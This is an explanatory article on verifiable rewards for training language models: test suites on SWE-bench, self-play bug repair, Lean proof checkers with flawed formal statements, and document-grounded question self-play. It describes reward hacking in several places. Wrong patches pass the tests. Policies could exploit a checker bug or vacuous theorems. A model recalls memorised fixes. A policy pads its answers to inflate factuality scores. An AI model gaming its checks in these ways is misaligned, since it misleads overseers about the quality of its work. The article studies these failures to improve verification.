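| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
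| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is stricter, because a valid patch can differ from the reference on a case the issue doesn't cover. The last row is closest to a policy in training, which has no access to the reference fix. Even there, the attacker saw the tests and was told to evade them. The 49 tasks also come from only two projects.

Rajan then looked at patches from agents that were trying to solve the task. SWE-smith, a collection of synthetic bugs, had released thousands of repair attempts as training examples, keeping those that passed the tests. Of 873 that Rajan checked, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case the issue describes, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. A similar check of another training set, R2E-Gym, gave 5.4%. All the reviewers were language models, so these figures are uncertain, but they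 suggest that wrong examples make up a modest share of such data even when a determined attacker could defeat many of the tests.

Tests added to catch wrong patches can also reject correct ones. Rajan had a model write tests to block the known wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%) also rejected the correct reference fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others contradicted the documented behaviour. Running each new test on the reference fix filters these out, but some of the remaining tests accept the wrong patch as well. A model acting as judge did not reliably catch them. In one run it reported that 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks had been repaired, but execution confirmed only one. A useful new test must pass on the correct patch and fail on the wrong one, and a developer can check both by running it. With both checks, Rajan's later pipeline produced working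 tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

### Right patches that fail

OpenAI found mostly the reverse problem in the same benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

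- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function by name although the issue never mentioned that name, so correct patches without it failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task description left out. In one case, the original code change had fixed three issues and the description covered only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

Many of these are specification errors, because the tests ran correctly but enforced requirements the solver could not have known. The 59.4% applies only to a sample of hard tasks, but it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, which still matters when the best models score around 80%.

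The second reason was contamination. The issues and their fixes are public, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or details of the problem text for some tasks. The two faults reinforce each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the reviewers considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning showed that it remembered the name of a required parameter from the software's release notes. Training on such a task would reward rollouts that recalled the original fix and count an equally good patch with a different parameter name as a failure.

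OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. This time the faults included tests with low coverage, which human reviewers named as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks. The benchmark's maintainers later spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Careful human work improves a test suite but evidently doesn't make it complete, since Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of them.

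### Self-play in real repositories

A repository, the full code of a software project with its history, contains much more to learn from than isolated functions. The system of Wei and colleagues, Self-play SWE-RL, uses repositories as raw material. The proposer breaks working software and the solver repairs it, with one 32-billion-parameter model in both roles:

1. The proposer explores a repository and works out how to run its tests. It then writes a patch that introduces a bug and a second patch that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it.
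2. Automatic checks confirm that the chosen tests pass on the original code, that enough of them fail after the bug, and that weakening the tests hides some of the failures. They also restore each changed file alone, to confirm that every file contributes to the bug.
3. The solver receives the broken code. Instead of an issue description, it sees the test changes in reverse, which show the behaviour it has to restore.
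4. The system puts the original test files back and runs them on the repaired code. The solver earns +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise.
5. A failed repair can become the starting point for a new, more tangled bug.

The proposer's reward is 1 − 1.8s when the solve rate s is strictly between 0 and 1, so a bug that the solver fixes in 2 of 8 attempts gives a reward of 0.55. The reward is −0.8 for a bug that the solver always or never fixes, and −1 for one that fails the checks.

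After 150 training steps, the model had gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a version trained on human-written issues and tests from the same repositories. Both benchmarks have the faults described above, but these affect the two versions alike, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the scores.

The way bugs were produced affected the results. A plain request for bugs produced trivial one-line changes and the weakest results. Asking the proposer to remove whole pieces of code worked better, and mixing these removals with reversals of past changes from the project's history worked best. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than generating new ones. But rewarding the proposer for difficulty rather than for any valid bug made almost no difference, which fits the small benefit of proposer training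 in AZR.

Wei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason not to optimise the proposer too hard. In chess, both players improve by trying to win, but a proposer can maximise its reward without teaching the solver anything. It gets the most reward when the solver passes its problems at a fixed rate, about 20% when the solver makes eight attempts. It could reach that rate by making success a matter of chance, or by lengthening one narrow kind of problem, such as multiplication, as the solver improves. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions and drawing on large, varied collections of real code.

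A milder form of this drift occurred in a study by Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026). *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* trained a 7-billion-parameter model to create and fix bugs in smaller programs. Tests can confirm that a change breaks a program, but not that a programmer would plausibly make that mistake. As training went on, the proposer drifted towards difficult, unrealistic bugs, and the solver got better at fixing bugs from language models but worse at fixing those from people. To counter this, the researchers added a reference set of 900 bugs from people and language models. The solver practised on some of them, and the proposer earned extra reward for bugs that resembled them. The average repair rate was 7.0 points higher than under ordinary self-play, with gains on both human and model bugs.

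Another problem is that many hard bugs produce no learning signal. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a model four attempts at each of 63 self-made bugs. It failed every attempt on 47 and passed every attempt on three, so 79.4% of the groups of attempts had zero advantage. A teacher model fixed 17 of the 47 at least once. Their method trains the solver to imitate the teacher's verified repairs on bugs that the solver always fails and the teacher fixes at least half the time. Reinforcement learning then uses bugs that the solver sometimes fixes, but less often than the teacher.

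Starting from 101 real issues, this method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%. In the same study, a version of Self-play SWE-RL reached only 29.1%, a gain about as large as the variation between evaluation runs. That version used a different model and far fewer source tasks than the original, so the result is not a failed replication, but it suggests that the original gains may not carry over to smaller set-ups. The teacher model scored 38.5% on the benchmark, and a developer training its strongest model would have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

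### Would a maintainer merge it?

The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, may reject a patch even if it behaves correctly. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the tests measure finished work than of what the agents could eventually produce.

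FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, aims to measure whether a project's maintainer would accept a patch. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* lists the criteria as correctness, the quality of any tests in the patch, style, fit with the project's standards, and whether the change keeps to the task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes version 1.1 as combining held-out tests with a rubric written by the project's maintainers. Version 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, keeps the same goal.

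A patch can fix the bug and pass every behavioural test but still fail FrontierCode because it rewrites unrelated files, duplicates an existing function or ignores the project's conventions. An interpreter can check some of FrontierCode's requirements, such as whether the project builds, but others need a judge to apply the rubric. A training loop that rewarded mergeable code would therefore need both, and the judge's errors would become part of the reward.

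## Using proof checkers as the source of reward

A proof checker comes close to an ideal verifier because a proof can cover every input, not just those a test suite's author chose, and a program can check each of its steps. However, the checker confirms only that a formal statement has been proved, and someone first has to translate the intended problem into that statement. Most of the remaining errors arise in this translation.

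### What the kernel checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Its users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is data of that type. This data, called a proof term, encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. A small program called the kernel checks that the term has the right type. For the statement "if P and Q, then Q and P", the term is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order.

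People seldom write such terms by hand. They use tactics, which are short commands that split a goal in two, say, or solve a linear equation, and the tactics build the term. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a : Nat, m = 2 * a)
    (hn : ∃ b : Nat, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : Nat, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
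  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` states that if m is twice some number a and n is twice some number b, then m + n is twice some number c. The proof takes a and b, sets c to a + b, and uses a tactic called `omega` for the arithmetic. If it had set c to a + b + 1, `omega` would have failed and Lean would have rejected the proof.

Now suppose that the translator writes "every" (∀) instead of "some" (∃) in the first condition:

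```lean
theorem even_sum_wrong (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∀ a : Nat, m = 2 * a)
    (hn : ∃ b : Nat, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : Nat, m + n = 2 * c := by
  have h0 := hm 0
  have h1 := hm 1
  exfalso
  omega
```

The condition now requires m to be twice every number, so m has to equal both 0 and 2. No such m exists, so the condition is contradictory and anything follows from it. The same four lines would also prove that m + n = 7. The proof is valid and Lean correctly accepts it, but the theorem is vacuous and has nothing to do with even numbers.

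A false positive about the formal statement itself is much rarer, and usually comes from the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that could make it report success on a theorem the kernel had never checked. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter checker that limits which axioms and tactics a proof may use. A developer who uses Lean as a reward needs equally strict checks during training and in the final evaluation, because a policy that comes across such a bug will be rewarded for exploiting it.

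### From verdict to reward

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that treats proving as a single-player game. The position consists of the known facts and the remaining goals, each move is a tactic, and Lean computes the next position. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts that must all be proved, only the longest branch counts. A proof with three opening tactics followed by branches of four and seven therefore scores −10 instead of −14, which encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

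In AlphaProof, a network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs, and a search adapted from AlphaZero explores the suggestions. The network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Mathlib proofs. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had formalised, so a Gemini language model turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and the network learned only from attempts that Lean had verified. Each of these proofs also had to pass a separate final check that it used only Lean's three standard axioms.

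Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 problems typical of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator got 60% right at the first attempt, with 81.3% in algebra but only 33.3% in combinatorics. These errors did little harm to training, because a mistranslated statement is still a definite claim that AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving.

Experts translated the 2024 IMO problems into formal language by hand to ensure accuracy. AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of extra training on variants of each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score matched that of a silver medallist. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, another model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

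Hubert and colleagues compare AlphaProof with two open provers on miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, and on part of PutnamBench, whose problems come from an undergraduate competition.

| Prover | Compute per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | not given | 80.7% | not given | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | not given | 88.9% | not given | 5.3% |
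| AlphaProof | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof with extra training | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The miniF2F scores are not strictly comparable, because AlphaProof used a corrected version of the benchmark. The gap on PutnamBench is too large for such differences to explain, though AlphaProof's highest score there required an enormous amount of computation.

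*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a simpler design. The model writes a whole proof as text, mixed with explanations in ordinary language, and learns through reinforcement learning to break hard theorems into subgoals. The model is openly available, and other groups have used its 7-billion-parameter version as a starting point for self-play.

### Self-play with theorems

Lean suits self-play because it can check any proof the solver finds, so the proposer only has to supply a well-formed statement, not an answer. In STP, a self-play prover by Dong and Ma, the proposer bases new theorems on ones that the solver has already proved. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that self-play provers of this type eventually stop improving. If the proposer's reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds, the proposer drifts towards complicated theorems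 that teach the solver nothing. Their method adds a model that scores the quality of each proposed theorem. After 200 rounds of training on about 3,300 target problems, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of them than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts per problem.

A valid proof is no evidence that a theorem was worth proposing. In a Lean experiment in *CompassPlay*, the proposer saw a solved theorem and earned more reward if training on its new theorem would change the solver in a similar way to training on the solved one. By iteration 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for this reward were near-copies of the one the proposer had seen, many with only the names changed, though the solver's proofs of them were valid. When the reward also depended on novelty, the method reached the same coverage of target theorems as a difficulty reward with 40% fewer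 GPU-hours, though each result comes from a single run.

By 2026 the strongest AI provers were working on research mathematics. Bailey and colleagues note that the leading methods now combine language models with elaborate search and agent software. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports new results in geometry that AI agents formalised in Lean, and in the same month OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about a central theory in particle physics. Only a specialist can tell whether the formal statement of a result at this level is the intended one.

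### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks. Their examples show how small omissions can change a problem completely:

| Fault in the formal statement | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory conditions | A repeating word must have no period shorter than N, but the condition also covers period 0, which every word has | Anything follows |
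| Missing part | An Olympiad problem asks for an inequality and the cases of equality, but the translation has only the inequality | Easier than intended |
| Missing condition | 997 points must give at least 1,991 distinct midpoints, but the points may all coincide | False, so unprovable |
| Lean's arithmetic | For natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0 in Lean | The meaning can change without an error message |

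The arithmetic fault arises because Lean's functions must return a value for every input. Mathlib, for example, sets 2/0 and the square root of −1 to 0. This is harmless if the statement excludes such inputs, but translators often fail to exclude them. *ProofVMM* (2026), a proposal for auditing Lean proofs, also reports observing this fault.

The audit's automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the benchmarks, containing about 10,300 problems in total. Most of the findings are warnings, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and some are false alarms. The checkers mechanically proved 398 of the findings. Half of those 398 are unsound axioms in ProverBench, which are statements assumed in a file that the prover should have had to prove. The 4,833 findings also include the same fault once for each copy of a benchmark it appears in, so dividing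 them by the number of problems doesn't give an error rate.

These faults can raise or lower provers' scores. Two provers had solved none of 20 problems with mechanically proven faults. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements by hand, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. But repairing statements that were weaker than intended lowered the provers' scores on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems.

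The faults also affect training. If a statement is unprovable, every rollout fails and GRPO gets no training signal from it. A vacuous statement is more dangerous because it can become an exploitable false positive. A policy can learn to look for contradictory conditions and use the same trick on other problems. In a similar case outside training, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than he had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, no one noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

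It is nearly true that a policy cannot trick Lean's kernel, but the reward also depends on the statement being proved and on the software that runs the check. Reward hacking may therefore still be possible, although Gupta and Joshi report that an earlier survey presented RLVR as effectively eliminating it because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

### How to check a translation

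Translation matters most for grading answers to questions in ordinary language. Suppose a problem asks for the largest possible value of some quantity, and the right answer is 12. If the policy answers 18, and the answer is translated only as the claim that the quantity never exceeds 18, the formal statement is true. Lean will then accept a proof of it, and the wrong answer will earn the reward.

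*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such errors occur in its system, which tries to prove the majority answer. The system uses three language models in sequence. The first writes up to eight formal versions of the question and its proposed answer, the second compares them with the original and selects one, and the third attempts a proof up to 16 times. This pipeline had the 84.5% precision mentioned earlier and accepted 88.0% of correct answers (its recall). A judge that read the answers without formalising them had 75.9% precision and 96.1% recall. The pipeline therefore made fewer false positives but more false negatives than the judge.

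Chen and colleagues put the prover's false-positive rate at zero and attribute the errors to the earlier stages. When they tested the comparison model separately, 87.7% of the translations it approved were faithful. A translation that fails to compile does less harm, because the majority answer then only goes unrewarded. The first model produced a statement that compiled for 95.4% of the problems in MATH-500 but only 66.7% of those in AIME 2025, so certificates will be scarcer on hard problems.

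Another common check is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the two versions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a failure of this check. A statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics, passed, but a review of the proof found that the statement's conditions contradicted each other. The project then added a mechanical test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and reruns the proof. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, and the conditions are probably contradictory. The faulty theorem about even numbers would fail this test, but a translation that leaves out half of the problem would pass because its conditions are consistent.

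If an expert has already formalised a problem, Lean can check a new translation directly against the expert's version. Hubert and colleagues had a low-compute version of AlphaProof try to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the expert's. They trained the translator on the successes, and its training set grew from about 7,000 examples to about 70,000. This is the most reliable of these checks, but it only works for problems that already have an expert translation.

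For everything else, a language model can narrow down what people have to read. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its reports were correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that models screen first and human reviewers make the final decision.

The geometry project took a more adversarial approach. Its Lean code at first assumed several published results without proof, and a single false assumption could have made the main theorem worthless. The researchers had an agent based on GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to prove a stronger theorem than they thought possible, or to find a counterexample to one of the assumed results. The agent did not prove the stronger theorem, but it found wrong claims in two of the published sources. The researchers then replaced the assumptions with formal proofs one by one. They still checked the main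 statements by hand, because a Lean proof does not show that the formal statement matches the published one.

The number of checked theorems can also mislead. *ProofVMM* traces a contribution of 21 kernel-accepted theorems to a shared proof project. None was needed for the main result, which remained unproved. A training loop that gave a reward for each accepted theorem would have rewarded this work.

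### What two certificates cover

OpenAI's physics proof, released on October 26, 2026, shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The computer check establishes that this conclusion follows from the formal definitions. Experts have to judge whether those definitions express what physicists mean by the theory, and a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that the proof had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests, which a proof checker cannot detect. The result settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open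 in late November.

In software, the formal statement is a specification, a precise account of what a program must or must not do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This guarantee is far stronger than passing a test suite, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program without memory errors can still compute the wrong result.

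### Where formal statements exist

Formal verification takes much less effort than it did until recently, but mostly because models can now do much of the proving. Someone still has to decide what the software should do. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the seL4 team also had to revise its specifications repeatedly until they matched the intended behaviour.

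Training a prover requires many formal statements, which also take substantial labour and compute to produce. For AlphaProof, experts first formalised about 2,500 problems by hand. Producing the 80 million machine translations then took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 TPU-days of the main reinforcement learning run. Verification also slows training in smaller projects. In JURY-RL, a step that took 100 seconds with an answer key took about 300 seconds at first with the Lean pipeline, although stored results reduced the extra time as answers began to repeat.

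Even within mathematics, coverage is uneven. AlphaProof left out Olympiad geometry because Mathlib had too little support for it. Hubert and colleagues add that competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research often needs new ones, which someone must define in Lean before a prover can use them. Outside mathematics and software, few questions have a formal statement. A proof from axioms can't settle whether a treaty is still in force or whether a drug lowers blood pressure, because the answers depend on records and measurements.

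## Using retrieved documents as the source of reward

When answers can't be checked by running code or by proof, a training loop can take its reference answers from a document, such as an official register of treaties in force. The proposer reads a page and writes a question with an answer found there. The solver gets the question without the page and has to answer from memory or search for the evidence. The reward depends on whether the solver's answer matches the proposer's.

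Reading an answer off a page is much easier than recalling or finding it, so a single model can be more reliable as proposer than as solver if it sees the document only when proposing. Without documents, both roles know the same things. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, attribute the stagnation of ungrounded self-play to this shared knowledge and to factual errors that build up as a model trains on its own answers. They cite R-Zero, whose vote-based labels fell from 79% to 63% accuracy.

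One page in the SPICE training corpus gives the diameters of the Sun (1,391,000 km) and the Moon (3,475 km) and the distance from the Earth to the Sun (149,600,000 km). It also explains that the Sun and Moon look the same size during a solar eclipse. Early in training, the proposer used this page to ask for the Moon's diameter. Later it asked about an alien planet whose moon, 3,475 km wide and 374,000 km away, exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. To find the distance to the star, the solver has to recall the Sun's diameter and set up a proportion:

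$$\frac{1{,}391{,}000\times 374{,}000}{3{,}475}\approx 149{,}700{,}000\ \text{km}$$

The proposer used the page's figure, 149,600,000 km, as the answer key. The question was multiple choice, so the solver could pick the nearest option and earn the reward. If the question had been free-form, the rule-based check would probably have rejected the solver's more exact answer. The page supplies a reliable number, but the model still has to write a question that the number correctly answers.

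### Search Self-play, step by step

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, test each question before training on it. One model plays both roles and can query a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A round runs like this:

1. The system draws a target answer from a list of 50,000, for example "Castle Drogo".
2. The proposer searches for related facts and works backwards to a question. It found that Edwin Lutyens designed the castle, and that he and Gertrude Jekyll laid out the garden at Hestercombe House. It then asked for the 20th-century castle in Devon by the architect who created that garden with Jekyll.
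3. Simple rules reject questions that are empty or very short, contain the answer, or involved no search.
4. A solver without search tools receives the question and all the pages the proposer retrieved, mixed with four unrelated ones. The question enters training only if this solver gives the target answer.
5. The ordinary solver sees only the question and makes five attempts, each with up to ten rounds of searching. In the example, it first identified Lutyens and then found the castle.
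6. A judge compares each answer with the target. The solver earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the proposer earns 1 minus the solve rate.

Since this reward also favours broken questions, the loop depends heavily on the answerability test in step 4. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2 on three benchmarks of simple questions and 36.5 on four that require combining facts. Self-play without the test raised these averages to only 49.5 and 36.7, while self-play with the test raised them to 60.0 and 41.6.

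The unrelated pages help catch questions that have a clear answer only within the retrieved documents. If the proposer retrieves five biographies and asks who was born earliest, the question has a clear answer among those five people but not on the open web. An unrelated biography of someone born earlier could expose the fault. Other ambiguous questions can still pass the test. For the target "Otis Williams", the proposer asked only for a "Temptations singer". This question can pass because the retrieved pages feature Williams, and random extra pages are unlikely to mention the group's other singers. A solver that searched freely answered David Ruffin, who also sang with the group, so its answer was correct but did not match the key.

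The model's average score across all seven benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 49.5. The base version, which had no instruction training, rose from 22.3 to 48.7, though part of that gain probably came from learning to use the search tool and the answer format. Self-play alone didn't match Search-R1, a model of the same size trained on human-written questions and answers, which scored 53.9, but adding self-play to Search-R1 raised its score to 55.7. The target answers came from existing question sets, including the training sets of two of the benchmarks, and a separate 32-billion-parameter model ran the answerability test, although Lu and colleagues describe their method as free of supervision.

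Training the proposer mattered more here than in AZR. When only the solver learned, the average reached 44.2, and the solver soon got about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions right. The proposer was also sensitive to small changes in its reward. A penalty of just 0.1 for invalid questions made its output more random until it produced almost no valid questions. Meanwhile, the solver's reward kept rising because the solver was practising on a small store of old questions.

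### Three other ways to use documents

SPICE removes the search engine, so its solver relies on memory and reasoning. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the search engine but drops the list of target answers. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to read long documents. Its proposer sees a few documents from a collection, while its solver gets the whole collection and must find the relevant passages.

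| System | What the solver has | Source of the answer key | Check on the question | Check on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Self-play | Search engine | List of existing answers | Answerable from the proposer's pages | Judge |
| SPICE | Nothing | Proposer, from a web page | Format only | Rules |
| Dr. Zero | Search engine | Proposer, from a starting page and searches | Format only | Exact match |
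| SPELL | All the documents | Proposer, from some of the documents | Format, and not answerable without documents | Rules or the model's own verdict |

SPICE raised the average scores of four base models on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks by 5.7 to 11.9 points. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 40.7 under AZR's method and 39.5 under R-Zero's. In a separate comparison on that model, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on the corpus. The choice of documents also affected what the model learned: training only on mathematical pages gave the best mathematics average (53.4) but only 29.8 on general reasoning, while training only on general pages gave 44.4 on mathematics and 37.0 on general reasoning.

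Dr. Zero came close to supervised training. Over seven benchmarks, it answered 32.6% of questions correctly with 3 billion parameters, against 32.7% for Search-R1, and 37.2% with 7 billion, against 38.4%. Progress stopped after two or three rounds, and the larger model fell to 36.0% in the third. In a one-round test with the smaller model, removing the starting page lowered the average from 30.4% to 24.5%, more than any other change. These percentages can't be compared with Search Self-play's scores, partly because Dr. Zero requires an exact match while Search Self-play uses a judge. Search-R1 with 7 billion parameters scores 38.4% in the Dr. Zero study and 53.9% in the Search Self-play study, although the versions and test samples also differ.

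SPELL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on long-document benchmarks from 38.2 to 47.2. A stronger reasoning model with 30 billion parameters gained only 2.0 points, but it gained nothing from training on a fixed set of questions written by another model. The solver is rewarded if its response contains the answer key or if the same model accepts the response in most of eight verdicts. The second check accepts correct paraphrases that the first misses, and removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points. However, because passing either check is enough, the solver is also rewarded for the false positives of both. Training keeps the model's verdicts partly grounded by favouring cases where they agree with the first check. Without this safeguard, the score fell by 1.5 points.

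None of these three systems tests whether a question has a single correct answer. Like AZR, Dr. Zero gives the proposer no difficulty reward when every attempt fails, but Yue and colleagues acknowledge that wrong and ambiguous answers remain. Yang and colleagues argue that a wrong answer key usually produces a solve rate near 0 or 1, which earns their proposer little. That argument doesn't cover ambiguous questions. If a solver names Williams half the time and Ruffin the other half, its solve rate is 50%, which earns the proposer the maximum reward in both SPELL and SPICE.

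A solve rate is also a poor measure of how much searching a question needs, as *SearchMaster* (2026) points out in proposing more specific rewards for search agents. In the Castle Drogo example, the question was meant to need three searches, but the solver needed only two.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

All four systems rely on short answers, but a biography or an explanation may contain dozens of claims, and training on mathematics and code may not make those claims more accurate. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that web searches supported 44.7% of the claims made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart. They suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy.

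To train for accuracy directly, they adapted an evaluation tool called VeriScore. A language model splits an answer into separate claims, the system searches the web for evidence on them, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports each one. Running these steps in parallel cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, which made the tool usable during training. If F of an answer's T claims have support, the full reward is

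$$r=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,w$$

The first term rewards precision, the share of claims with support. The second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance and general quality, with w equal to 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count.

Rewarding precision alone invites short answers, because one safe claim can be 100% precise. This happened when the researchers sampled ten answers per question and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They then applied reinforcement learning with different combinations of the three terms:

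| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

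The precision reward did not make answers less detailed here, probably because 1 is added to the denominator, so one supported claim out of one scores only 0.5, while 50 out of 50 scores 0.98. Instead, the policy padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made the padding worse, even though precision and the number of supported claims both rose. The judge rated this version's answers lowest, but a developer who tracked only those two measures would have picked it.

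The relevance term largely fixed this, but it made the reward depend partly on a judge. Chen and colleagues also evaluated the answers automatically, without human checks. They used the original VeriScore and a different judge, which reduces the risk that the policy had merely adapted to the training checker. Even in the version they chose, almost a third of claims lacked support.

A stricter alternative is an all-or-nothing reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an answer earns a reward of 1 only if the retrieved evidence supports everything in it, and on short questions the model may say it does not know. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes this signal as sparse but robust. The all-or-nothing reward removes the incentive to hide a false claim among many true ones, but it also favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, a ten-claim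 answer passes 82% of the time and a 50-claim answer only 36%. The method relies on a KL penalty to preserve the original model's correct answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a checklist of facts prepared before training, and adds separate rewards for quality and format and a penalty for excessive length.

### When the corpus is wrong, old or silent

Grounding in documents ensures at most that the answer key agrees with the page, although Liu and colleagues write that it ensures factual accuracy. If the page is wrong, training rewards the solver for repeating the error. Outdated pages cause a similar problem. If the documents come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the key for a question about who currently leads a country names the 2018 leader, and a solver that correctly names the present leader may get no reward.

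A corpus can also lack evidence for a true claim. VeriScore's precision counts only supported claims as correct, so such a claim lowers the score. Training on this reward therefore encourages a policy to favor well-documented subjects and widely repeated facts. This may be desirable in a general assistant, but it would hinder a model meant to report new or obscure findings.

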